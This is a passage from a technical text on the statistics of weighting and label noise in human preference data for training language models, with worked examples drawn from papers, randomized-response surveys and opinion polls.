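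Accuracy can also miss the effects of post-stratification, because weighting can move a predicted probability from 70% to 60% without changing the predicted answer. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), a review of health research, cites a study in which five prediction methods, including a deep network, predicted outcomes for individuals with similar accuracy whether or not they used survey weights.

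### PAIR and simulated annotators

Eckman and colleagues measured both kinds of change in their PAIR experiment. They started from 3,000 tweets with 12 labels each for offensive language and for hate speech, and invented a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator. Type A annotators are β percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B annotators are β points more likely. They varied β from 5 to 30, simulated labels for four training sets, and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, five times on each set with different random seeds.

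The table shows the number of labels per tweet and the resulting shift in the average label when β is 30 points. The calculation assumes that no probability reaches 0% or 100%.

| Training set | Labels from A and B | Different labels | Effective labels | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 and 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 and 3 | 9 | 9 | −10 points |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 and 3 | 12 | 12 | −15 points |
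| Adjusted by PAIR | 6 and 3, plus copies of the 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

PAIR copies each type B label once, which gives it a weight of 2. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2)² / (6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 144 / 18 = 8. The adjusted set has 12 rows, the same as the representative set, but only two-thirds as many effective labels. Discarding three type A labels would also balance the set, but would leave only 6 labels.

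Eckman and colleagues measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and the share of the original annotators who applied the label. For offensive language, the gap for the adjusted set closely matched the gap for the representative set at every β, while the gaps for the unbalanced sets widened as β grew. The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed among the four sets.

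The loss of effective labels did little visible harm because the model learned from 2,000 tweets, and random errors in their labels largely average out. A shift in the same direction on every tweet does not average out, so the experiment is a good test of whether copying removes bias but a weak test of how much it increases variance. The design effect is only 9/8, and the simulated type B labels represent type B people perfectly. The five seeds vary the training run but not the simulated labels, so the spread between their results leaves out the sampling noise that weighting increases.

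For hate speech, PAIR did not clearly improve calibration. When β was between 10 and 20 points, even the representative set did worse than the other three. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. The scoring probably contributed too, because it compared predictions with the original annotators' labels instead of the simulated population's. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and β is 20 points, type A's probability stays at zero while type B's rises to 20%, so the simulated population's rate is 10%. A model that correctly predicts 10% is then scored as 10 points off. The smaller unbalanced set, with a rate of 6.7%, appears better calibrated because it under-represents type B. On tweets that 40–60% of the original annotators had labelled hateful, where this problem does not arise, the adjusted and representative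 sets performed similarly and better than the unbalanced ones.

### Democratic Preference Optimization

Sana and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing demographic weighting on real preference labels. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, uses the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. The lottery chooses among panels of 145 PRISM raters that match the US adult population, which gives each rater i a probability π_i of selection. One version trains on the labels of a single panel drawn by the lottery, and the other trains on the labels of all 1,394 raters, weighted by π_i.

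According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the model that a PRISM participant rated highest on the first turn continued the conversation, and the participant scored two of its responses on each later turn. Sana and colleagues turned every pair of responses with different scores into a preference label, even if the scores differed by only one point. They used the resulting 57,750 pairs to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by DPO.

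The evaluation used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. A language model wrote 40 questions for each principle, and GPT-5.2 ranked the trained models' answers five times per question. Each model's score in the next table is the average number of the other four models it beat per ranking, so 2 is average. All figures are for the largest model, and the numbers of passes are calculated from the step counts.

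| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes over the data | Score | Passes in the rerun | Score in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 | 12 | 2.44 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 | 7 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 | 2 | 1.94 |
| No preference training | – | – | 0 | 1.49 | 0 | 1.50 |

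The comparison between the weighted and unweighted pools best isolates the effect of the weights, because the labels and the number of steps were the same. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6–53.4%. The panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

### Why the smaller panel scored higher

The panel's advantage is surprising because the weighted pool contains more information. An effective sample size is never less than the total weight divided by the largest weight. The weights here are the selection probabilities, which add up to 145, the size of the panel, and never exceed 1. The weighted pool's effective sample size is therefore at least 145, and it equals 145 only if the lottery always selects the same people.

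Both versions also have the same objective on average. The panel's loss is the average loss of its members, and rater i is a member with probability π_i. The panel's loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is therefore (1 / 145) Σ π_i L_i, where L_i is rater i's average loss. This is also the weighted pool's loss. A single panel's loss differs from it by a random error from the draw. If training minimised the weighted loss completely, no panel could produce a model with a lower weighted loss. The panel's higher score must come from chance in which raters were drawn, from differences in training, or from an evaluation that measures something other than this loss.

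Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, so the result could well reflect which people happened to be drawn for it. On an evenly split question, two random samples of 145 people would typically differ by about 6 percentage points, though how much such differences affect a trained model's score is unknown. The ranking was the same for all three sizes of model, but all three were trained on the same panel's labels, so this does not show whether another panel's labels would produce the same ranking. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States.

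Repeated training on the same data is at least as plausible an explanation. Every model received 3,538 updates, which made two passes over the full pool but about 20 over the panel's data. The scores rise with the number of passes, with the panel highest, then the US sample, then the two versions of the full pool. The models had no earlier training as chat assistants, so extra passes might have improved their answers for reasons unrelated to demographics.

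The panel's model had moved further from its starting parameters than the weighted pool's model, so Sana and colleagues retrained the panel's model for 2,200 steps, which made the distances nearly equal. Its score fell only from 2.46 to 2.44. Larger parameter changes are therefore less likely to explain the result, but the retraining still went through the panel's data about 12 times. Training a model for the same number of steps on data from 145 raters chosen without regard to demographics would show how much of the advantage comes from repetition.

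Batch noise may also have contributed. The panel corrects the demographic mix through the choice of raters, as resampling does, while weighting the pool corrects it within each batch. Sana and colleagues divide by each batch's total weight, which reduces the effect of large weights, and the implied batch size is only about 32. The weighted model may therefore have been trained with a milder correction than the formula specifies. Choosing raters with probability π_i and weighting their labels equally would avoid this.

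The published intervals can't settle the matter because they leave out the variance that the design effect measures, which comes from recruiting other raters or drawing another panel. Sana and colleagues resampled GPT-5.2's 15,000 rankings for the scores and resampled questions for the win rates. Their intervals therefore show how much the results would vary if the same trained models faced other rankings or questions. The interval for the panel's score, 2.44–2.48, would be just as narrow if the panel had contained ten people. To estimate the missing variance, researchers would have to draw several panels and bootstrap the raters in the weighted pool, training a new model each time.

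## Label noise in a small, heavily weighted group

The calculations so far assume that every label records what the rater preferred, but raters also misclick, lose concentration and answer without reading. Weighting multiplies these mistakes too, so a few wrong labels from group C, whose 20 raters each have a weight of 6, can reduce precision more than a hundred wrong labels from group A.

### Errors and genuine disagreement

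In the simplest model of label noise, each label from group h has a probability ε_h of recording the opposite of the rater's preference. This flip rate is the same whichever response the rater preferred. Accidental clicks on the wrong button fit this model.

Carelessness leads to the same model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a rater considers each question properly with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. Half the coin tosses match the rater's preference, so the flip rate is ε = (1 − η) / 2. A rater who ignores 40% of the questions has a flip rate of 20%. The rate reaches 50% if they ignore every question, and their labels then contain no information.

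Raters who label carefully can still disagree because their preferences differ. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question, two careful people drawn from it at random disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the disagreement rate between raters can't serve as an error rate.

Checking raters against an expert has the same weakness. Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers the first response, and q the probability that the expert does. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the two labels match with probability

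(1 + ηc) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½).

Suppose p is 20%, as in group C, and q is 80%. Then c is −0.36, so a careful rater matches the expert only 32% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who tosses a coin. A developer who dismissed raters for disagreeing with the expert would lose the careful members of group C and keep the careless ones.

### What flips do to a raw average

A label favours the first response if the rater prefers it and the label is right, or if the rater prefers the second response and the label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives the observed share:

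θ′ = θ(1 − ε) + (1 − θ)ε = (1 − 2ε)θ + ε.

The bias is θ′ − θ = ε(1 − 2θ). Flips move the share towards an even split, and the bias is largest when opinion is most lopsided. At an even split, the flips in each direction cancel.

Their effect on the variance is limited, because a yes-or-no label can't have a variance above ¼. Substituting θ′ into θ′(1 − θ′) gives

θ′(1 − θ′) = ¼ − (1 − 2ε)²(θ − ½)².

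At θ = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 with or without flips. At θ = 0.8, a flip rate of 20% lowers the observed share to 0.68 and raises the variance from 0.16 to 0.218.

Label flips harm a raw average mainly by biasing it. Suppose 55% of group A, 50% of group B and 20% of group C truly prefer the first response, and only group C's labels are subject to flips, each with a 20% chance. The observed share in group C is then 32% on average, which makes the weighted population estimate 1.44 points too high. The standard error rises only from 1.77 to 1.88 points.

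With the number of raters fixed, the bias grows in proportion to the weight and the variance in proportion to its square. Group C's flips would shift the population estimate by 0.24 points at a weight of 1 and by 1.44 points at a weight of 6. Group C's contribution to the variance would be 36 times as large at the higher weight. Recruiting more people from group C would reduce that variance, but not the bias. With 120 raters at a weight of 1 and the same flip rate, the bias would still be 1.44 points, because group C would still count for 12% of the estimate.

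The errors cancel at an even split only if they are equally likely in both directions. Stanley Warner worked through both cases in *Randomized Response* (1965), a paper about survey questions that people prefer to evade. If half the population belongs to a group, and 10% of members and 10% of non-members misreport, the estimated share stays at 50%. If only the members misreport, it falls to 45%. Preference labels could have one-sided errors like this if raters felt that one response was the respectable choice.

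### The variance cost of a correction

A developer who knows the flip rate can solve for the true share. If ȳ is the observed share in a group, the corrected estimate is

θ̂ = (ȳ − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the variance, but dividing by 1 − 2ε divides the variance by the square of that number. The variance of the corrected population estimate is therefore

Var(θ̂) = Σ_h W_h² θ′_h(1 − θ′_h) / [n_h(1 − 2ε_h)²].

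Warner derived this correction for noise that the researcher adds on purpose. Each respondent uses a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to "A" with probability p and to "B" otherwise, and the respondent says only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" doesn't reveal which group that is, so people have less reason to lie. The answers follow the flip model with ε = 1 − p. Warner calculated that with p at 75% and an evenly divided population, a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 400 people, compared with 100 who answer directly and truthfully. The formula gives the same ratio, since 1 / (1 − 0.5)² = 4.

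Warner also separated the variance due to sampling from the variance due to the spinner. For a single label, the two parts are

θ(1 − θ) + ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)².

The second part doesn't depend on θ. At a flip rate of 20% it is 0.44, which is more than the largest variance a clean label can have. The corrected estimate is therefore still quite uncertain, even for a group whose members all agree.

When opinion is close to evenly split in every group, the correction changes the design effect from Σ_h W_h² / a_h to

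design effect = Σ_h (W_h² / a_h) / (1 − 2ε_h)².

The table gives the resulting effective sample size for the invented pool, which is 660 without flips.

| Known flip rate | Flips in group C only | Flips in group A only | Flips in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 594 | 612 | 535 |
| 10% | 521 | 554 | 423 |
| 20% | 358 | 412 | 238 |
| 30% | 189 | 237 | 106 |
| 40% | 53 | 72 | 26 |

A flip rate of 20% produces about 4 wrong labels in group C and about 140 in group A, but the errors in group C reduce the effective sample size by 302, while those in group A reduce it by 248. The reduction is larger for group C because the correction for flipped labels multiplies a group's contribution to the variance by 2.8, and group C already contributed 48% of the variance, compared with 34% for group A.

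With so few raters, correcting for the flips can increase the total error. In the example with true shares of 55%, 50% and 20%, the uncorrected estimate has a bias of 1.44 points and a standard error of 1.88, for a total error of 2.37 points. The corrected estimate has no bias, but its standard error is 2.51. The two total errors are equal with about 1,340 raters in the same mix. With 10,000 raters, the total error is 1.56 points without the correction and 0.80 with it. Warner found the same pattern. In one comparison, doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 people made the spinner more accurate than direct questions that some people answered falsely.

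Correcting for flipped labels can also produce an impossible estimate when a group is small. In the original data, 4 of the 20 raters in group C chose the first response. If the flip rate is 20%, the corrected share is zero and the population estimate falls from 49.4% to 47.0%. If the flip rate is 25%, the corrected share is −10%. Warner noted that estimates outside the range from 0 to 1 are possible but unlikely in large samples, and group C has only 20 raters.

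### Correcting the loss of a reward model

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply a similar correction to direct preference optimisation, and they show that it also works for reward models. For each label, their loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded preference − ε × loss for the opposite preference] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss the clean label would have given. It has the same effect as replacing each label y, coded 1 or 0, with (y − ε) / (1 − 2ε). At a flip rate ε of 20%, the labels become 1.33 and −0.33. This is Warner's estimator applied to one label at a time.

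The increase in variance is also the same. In the sandwich formula A⁻¹BA⁻¹, the correction leaves the curvature A unchanged but divides the label variance in the noise term B by (1 − 2ε_h)². For a coefficient that depends only on group C's labels, the demographic weight cancels but this divisor remains. If 60% of group C truly prefer the first kind of response, a known flip rate of 20% raises the standard error of the reward difference from 0.46 to 0.77.

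Chowdhury and colleagues prove that reaching a given accuracy takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would with clean data. They tested the method on a small language model that wrote film reviews. A sentiment classifier decided which of two reviews was better, and they flipped 40% of these preferences at random (ε = 0.4). By the formula, their 10,000 training pairs were equivalent to about 400 clean ones.

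| Labels and loss used to train the reward model | Average score of the resulting reviews |
|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 |
| Noisy labels, ordinary loss | 0.78 |
| Noisy labels, label smoothing | 0.87 |
| Noisy labels, corrected loss | 0.94 |

The test suited the method because the flips were uniform and positive sentiment is easy to learn. The test doesn't show how well the correction would work if flip rates differed between groups.

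Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. This pulls the fitted scores towards zero, which the flipped labels have already done. If 80% of people prefer a response and the flip rate is 20%, the observed share is 68%, and smoothing at the same rate lowers the target to about 61%. Chowdhury and colleagues call smoothing biased for this reason, but it beat the ordinary loss in their reward-model test. Smoothing also limits the influence of each label. At a rate of 20%, it reduces the maximum effect of one rater in group C on the weighted estimate for a single question from 0.6 points to 0.36, while the corrected loss raises it to 1.0.

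A developer who knows the flip rate can also fit the model's predicted probability of the recorded label, (1 − 2ε)σ(z) + ε, by maximum likelihood. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this loss as biased too, because its average differs from the clean loss. But if the flip model is right, maximising the likelihood still recovers the true scores with enough data. This method is a reasonable choice, and it avoids labels such as 1.33.

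### When the flip rate is uncertain

Warner could set the spinner, so he knew p exactly. A developer has to estimate ε and can't do so from the preference labels alone. An observed share of 32% could come from a true share of 20% with a flip rate of 20%, or from a true share of 32% with no flips.

A small error Δ in the flip rate changes a group's corrected share by about

Δ × (2θ − 1) / (1 − 2ε).

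The error makes almost no difference when a group is evenly split, but it matters when the group has a clear preference. If the observed share in group C is 32%, the corrected share is 27.5% with a flip rate of 10%, 20% with a flip rate of 20%, and 5% with a flip rate of 30%. The population estimate changes by 2.7 points between flip rates of 10% and 30%.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning the flip rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on labels left out of training. Group C's twenty raters provide very little data for this. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose asking each rater some questions twice. In their model, if attentive raters always repeat their answers, the share of contradictory pairs equals the flip rate. If that rate is 20%, repeating one question per rater would estimate it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points in group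 A and 9 in group C. In the example with true shares of 55%, 50% and 20%, that uncertainty would raise the standard error of the corrected population estimate from 2.5 to about 2.7 points.

The flip rate inferred from contradictions also depends on the model of rater error. If raters answer a question twice and make independent mistakes, they contradict themselves with probability 2ε(1 − ε), where ε is the flip rate. Contradictions on 20% of repeated questions then imply a flip rate of 11%, not 20%. With flips only in group C, the effective sample size would be 501 instead of 358. Attentive raters also change their minds on close questions, which makes them look careless. Liu, Wang and colleagues allow for this with a separate parameter, which a developer would have to estimate or assume.

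Correcting every group with a single pooled flip rate can make the population estimate worse than no correction. Suppose the true rate is 20% in group C and 5% in the others, so the average over the 1,000 raters is 5.3%. Correcting at that average gives group C a share of about 30%, when the truth is 20%. The population estimate is then 1.2 points too high, compared with 1.1 points without any correction, because the pooled rate removes a small opposite error in group A but leaves most of the error in group C. Near an even split, the pooled method would have an effective sample size of 528, compared with 336 for the correct group rates, because it corrects group C too little.

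Some evidence still supports using a pooled rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in raters' scores in the PluriHarms dataset. With only 100 raters, they could not rule out small effects. A developer could start from the pooled rate and adjust each group's rate only as far as that group's answers to repeated questions justify.

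### A single careless rater

Carelessness can be spread evenly among raters or concentrated in a few of them. Group C would have a flip rate of 20% if all 20 raters ignored 40% of the questions, or if 8 of them ignored every question and the other 12 ignored none. When each rater gives only one label, nobody can tell from the data which case occurred.

Collecting more labels from a careless rater does not remove the error they add to the population estimate. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people choose the longer of two responses, and careful raters in group C do so 20% of the time. A group C rater who tosses a coin on every question will choose the longer response about 50% of the time, and more labels only bring their average closer to 50%. Because this rater has 0.6% of the total weight, the population estimate is 0.18 percentage points too high on average, whether they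 give ten labels or a thousand. In group A, where each rater has a seventh of the weight, the same person would cause an error of 0.026 percentage points if careful raters there also chose the longer response 20% of the time.

Eight such raters in group C would raise the estimate by 1.44 points, the same amount as if the carelessness were spread evenly across the group's raters. But if 40% of potential recruits toss coins, the number in a pool of 20 will vary around 8 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which adds 0.39 points to the standard error of the estimate. This variation is one source of the intraclass correlation between a rater's labels, so collecting more labels from the same raters can't reduce it.

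When carelessness is concentrated in a few raters, a developer can find and remove them. Removing the 8 careless raters leaves 12 good ones and, near an even split, gives the whole pool an effective sample size of 501. Keeping all 20 and correcting for the average flip rate gives 358. In general, removing careless raters keeps a fraction η of a group's information, while the correction keeps only η². The gain depends on correctly identifying the careless raters.

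Asking the same questions twice quickly exposes raters who choose at random between two answers, since only 1 in 32 of them would repeat all their answers to five questions. Partial carelessness is harder to detect. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from one who is attentive at most 80% or 90% of the time. For three of four preference datasets, the expert would need between 100 and 500 labels per rater, because most of the choices were close. Repeating questions often required fewer labels, but a rater who answers 40 questions in total could not provide enough for either method.

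### How noisy preference data are

Published estimates of label noise vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the program Cleanlab to flag potentially wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
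| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These percentages are not flip rates. If 47.8% of the labels in SHP were random flips, its 355,456 labels would carry only as much information as about 700 clean ones. Cleanlab flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and these can as easily be sincere minority preferences as mistakes. Pan and colleagues also score each response separately, so the loser of a comparison between two good responses may look mislabelled. They argue against assuming one noise rate for a whole dataset, since complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement.

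Liu, Wang and colleagues cite rates above 20% in many datasets, but their sources for this date from 2023.

Comparing a rater's scores with their own other scores avoids confusing noise with disagreement between people. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to two very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of 683 such pairs in PRISM and in 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. This is good evidence that people's scores are unstable, but it doesn't give a value for ε, because a change of mood can raise the scores of both responses in a comparison without changing which one the rater prefers.

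The same paper gives reason to doubt that label flips are symmetric. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive. The scale could explain part of this, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Some of the excluded raters may also have been sincerely more permissive, in which case filtering them out removes real preferences along with noise.

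### Two analogies from opinion polls

Opinion polls show what can happen when a few answers carry large weights. They are only an analogy for preference labels, because the respondents gave their own views or described themselves, and nobody trained a reward model on their answers.

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, a tracking poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times generally put Donald Trump ahead, while most other polls favoured Hillary Clinton. Nate Cohn of the New York Times traced part of the difference to a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois who supported Trump. Gelman (2016, *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*) quotes Cohn's finding that the man sometimes had 30 times the weight of the average respondent, and that he alone had raised Trump's support among Black voters in the poll to double digits.

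His effect on the national result was smaller. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, replied that excluding this respondent would move the popular-vote estimate by less than one percent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016), his effect was often under a point, and another heavily weighted young Black man supported Clinton and pushed the estimate the other way. A weight of 30 in a sample of 3,000 would give one person 1% of the total weight, not much more than the 0.6% each group C rater has in the invented pool.

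Other choices in the weighting mattered at least as much. The pollsters also weighted by how people said they had voted in 2012, and some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner. Removing this weighting usually shifted the result by one or two points and changed the leader in 3 of the poll's 14 weeks. Princeton Election Consortium's *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* reports that the economist Ernie Tedeschi reweighted the data to census demographics and got results closer to the polling averages.

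Nothing suggests that the man in Illinois misreported his preference, so his case illustrates sampling variance rather than label noise. A careless answer with the same weight would have moved the estimate just as far. Kapteyn defended the large weights, arguing that they gave an unbiased, if noisier, estimate and that the poll's confidence intervals allowed for them. Gelman disputed that the estimate was unbiased and recommended a regression model that shares information between demographic groups, so that one person in a small group has less influence.

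False answers can also cluster in the groups that receive the largest weights. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes people who rush through surveys for the reward. The share of people licensed to operate a nuclear submarine rounds to zero, but in one sample of people who had signed up online, 12% of adults under 30 said they had such a license, as did 24% of those who described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else.

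In a December 2023 poll that recruited people in the same way, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited American Trends Panel the same question, 3% of that age group agreed. For false respondents to explain the whole difference, they would have to be about 18% of the young adults in the online poll if they always agreed with the statement, or about 36% if they answered at random.

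Many of these respondents probably did not belong to the groups they claimed. Pew Research Center suggests that they claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers particularly want respondents from those groups. Under-represented groups have the largest weights for much the same reason. If 10 of the 1,000 raters in the invented pool answered at random and all claimed to belong to group C, they would make up 1% of the raters but have 6% of the total weight.

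Screening for bogus respondents helps, but it also removes honest people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three screening methods on an online sample of 11,114 US adults. Before any screening, 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, which is very unlikely for someone answering honestly.

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Share of the rest with at least 10 "yes" answers |
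|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station | 18% | 1% |
| Automated checks by a commercial service | 48% | 2% |
| Matching names and addresses to voter records | 64% | 12% |

Checking respondents against voter records made the problem worse because many honest people refused to give their names and addresses, while some false respondents gave details that matched a real voter. The share of respondents flagged by the trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among non-Hispanic white respondents. If a developer's screening removed raters from group C at a higher rate, the remaining members would need even larger weights. All three methods also slightly increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Mercer attributes this to false respondents'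 tendency to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had offset part of the error before they were removed.

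## Estimating and comparing the preferences of single groups

A developer may want to know what group C prefers, for instance to check whether a trained model serves the group's members worse than everyone else. The invented pool has 1,000 raters, but only the 20 in group C provide direct evidence of the group's preferences.

### The precision of one group's estimate

A weight shared by everyone in a group cancels out of the group's own average. Weighting group C up by a factor of 6 therefore adds no information about group C, and its effective sample size is still 20. When the group's preferences are split nearly evenly, the standard error of its estimated preference share is 11.2 percentage points. Correcting for a known label flip rate of 20% would raise that to 18.6 points.

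In the original data, 4 of the 20 raters in group C preferred the first response. A 95% Wilson interval, which suits small samples better than two standard errors either side, runs from 8% to 42%. Group C might be nearly unanimous for the second response or lean only modestly towards it. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 100 raters from group C, and so a pool of 5,000 with the same mix of groups.

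### When weights vary within a group

Developers often adjust for several demographic variables at once. A common method, raking, scales the weights so that the weighted sample matches the population on one variable, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until it matches on all of them. Raters in the same group can then have different weights, and applying Kish's formula to the weights of the group's members alone gives the group's effective sample size.

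Suppose half of group C's population is over 40, but only 5 of its 20 raters are. Giving the older raters a weight of 12 and the younger ones a weight of 4 corrects the age mix and keeps the group's total weight at 120. The effective sample size of group C is then

120² / (5 × 12² + 15 × 4²) = 14,400 / 960 = 15.

Group C's standard error rises from 11.2 to 12.9 points, and the effective size of the whole pool falls from 660 to 570. The adjustment may be worth this loss of precision. If three of the older raters and one of the younger ones prefer the first response, group C's share becomes (3 × 12 + 1 × 4) / 120 = 33%, compared with 20% before the adjustment.

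Raking can also make a single group's estimate worse. Suppose 10 of the 20 raters in group C are over 40, which matches group C's population, but groups A and B have too few older raters. Matching the age distribution of the whole population might then give older raters three times the weight of younger ones in every group. In group C, older raters now have a weight of 9 and younger raters a weight of 3, so the older raters count for 75% of the group instead of half, and the group's effective sample size falls to 16. A developer who only wants group C's preferences should match the weights to the ages of group C's own population, or leave age out of the weighting.

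### The difference between two groups

Different people supply the labels in each group, so the variances add:

Var(θ̂_A − θ̂_C) = θ_A(1 − θ_A) / n_A + θ_C(1 − θ_C) / n_C.

The table gives standard errors near an even split.

| Difference | Standard error | Share of variance from the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | 3.5 points | 71% |
| A − C | 11.3 points | 97% |
| B − C | 11.6 points | 93% |
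| C − whole population | 9.9 points | 98% (from C) |

The comparison of A with C is almost as precise as it would be if the developer knew A's share exactly. Another 700 raters from group A would leave the standard error at 11.3 points, while another 20 from group C would lower it to 8.1. The standard error in the last row is slightly smaller because the population estimate includes group C, so part of the error cancels.

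The observed gap between A and C is 35 points, about three standard errors, which is good evidence that the groups disagree. But if the true gap were only 20 points, a standard test at the 5% level would miss it more than half the time.

Developers sometimes have to infer which group a person belongs to, which can add bias to the sampling error in comparisons between groups. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) simulated such comparisons and found that sampling error mattered more than this bias in most scenarios. The paper predicts the same in practice for very small groups, some of which make up less than 1% of a sample.

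### Why average absolute gaps are too large

To summarise disagreement among many groups, researchers often average the absolute differences between their estimates. A signed difference is right on average because errors in each direction cancel. Taking the absolute value makes negative differences positive, so the errors no longer fully cancel and the average is too high. If groups A and C had identical preferences, the average absolute gap between their estimates would still be about 9 points, which is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error. With a true gap of 10 points, the average would be about 12. With a true gap of 35 points, the bias would nearly disappear because errors would almost never reverse the sign.

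Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups have this upward bias. On average, the observed variance across groups equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so subtracting that mean removes the bias.

In the original data, with shares of 55%, 50% and 20%, the observed variance is 358 squared percentage points. Noise accounts for only about 31 of these, so the disagreement is clearly real. If 9 of the 20 raters in group C had preferred the first response, the shares would have been 55%, 50% and 45%, with an observed variance of 25. The expected variance from noise alone would be 45, so the corrected estimate would be negative, and Lum and colleagues would set it to zero.

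Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem, because it resamples from estimates that are already noisy and so adds noise again. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues gave 100 groups of 50 people the same true performance. Even with the correction above, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. After a further correction for the noise from resampling, they contained zero more than 99% of the time.

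The bias also distorts comparisons between demographic variables. Dividing the same people evenly into more groups makes each group's estimate noisier, so a variable with 40 categories can appear more divisive than one with 15 even when the true disagreement is the same.

### Rank shifts in HUMAINE

HUMAINE, a project of the recruitment company Prolific, compares groups' preferences on a much larger scale. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, reports on 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two anonymous models at once and chose the better one. The project recruited them from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group. It ranked 28 language models using a hierarchical model with the group adjustments and census weights described earlier.

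To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues averaged the absolute differences between a model's rank within a group and its overall rank. The average was 2.8 places for age, 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

The bias that Lum and colleagues describe can affect these averages. Each comparison involves two of the 28 models, so a model appears in roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per group, and its raw win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the models' true win rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), noise alone would shift a model by about 2.5 places on average in a ranking by raw win rate.

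HUMAINE's hierarchical model reduces this noise by pulling each group's adjustments towards zero. Its starting assumption is that a typical adjustment would change a model's chance of winning an even contest by only about 2 percentage points, although enough data can override this. The true shifts could be larger or smaller than the published ones, because pulling adjustments towards zero understates disagreement while averaging absolute differences overstates it. The paper gives no interval for the average shifts, and neither its main text nor its appendix estimates how large they would be if the groups agreed. One way to estimate this would be to shuffle the age labels among participants, refit the hierarchical model and recalculate the average shift.

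Noise is a poor explanation for age coming first, though. HUMAINE has three age groups in each country, against four ethnic groups and three or five political ones, so the age groups should be no noisier than the others. Tie rates, which don't depend on ranks, also suggest a real age difference. Participants aged 18–34 declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons and those aged 55 and over in 12.5%, a difference of nearly four standard errors if the comparisons are independent.

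The appendix also examines combinations of characteristics, where the samples are much smaller. It reports that in Britain, some combination of politics and ethnicity had a tie rate 8.5 points away from what the two characteristics would predict separately. But only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, and with a tie rate of 10%, a cell of that size has a standard error of 5.9 points. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that such sparse cells may have enlarged the British estimates.

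### When the worst-off group is the noisiest

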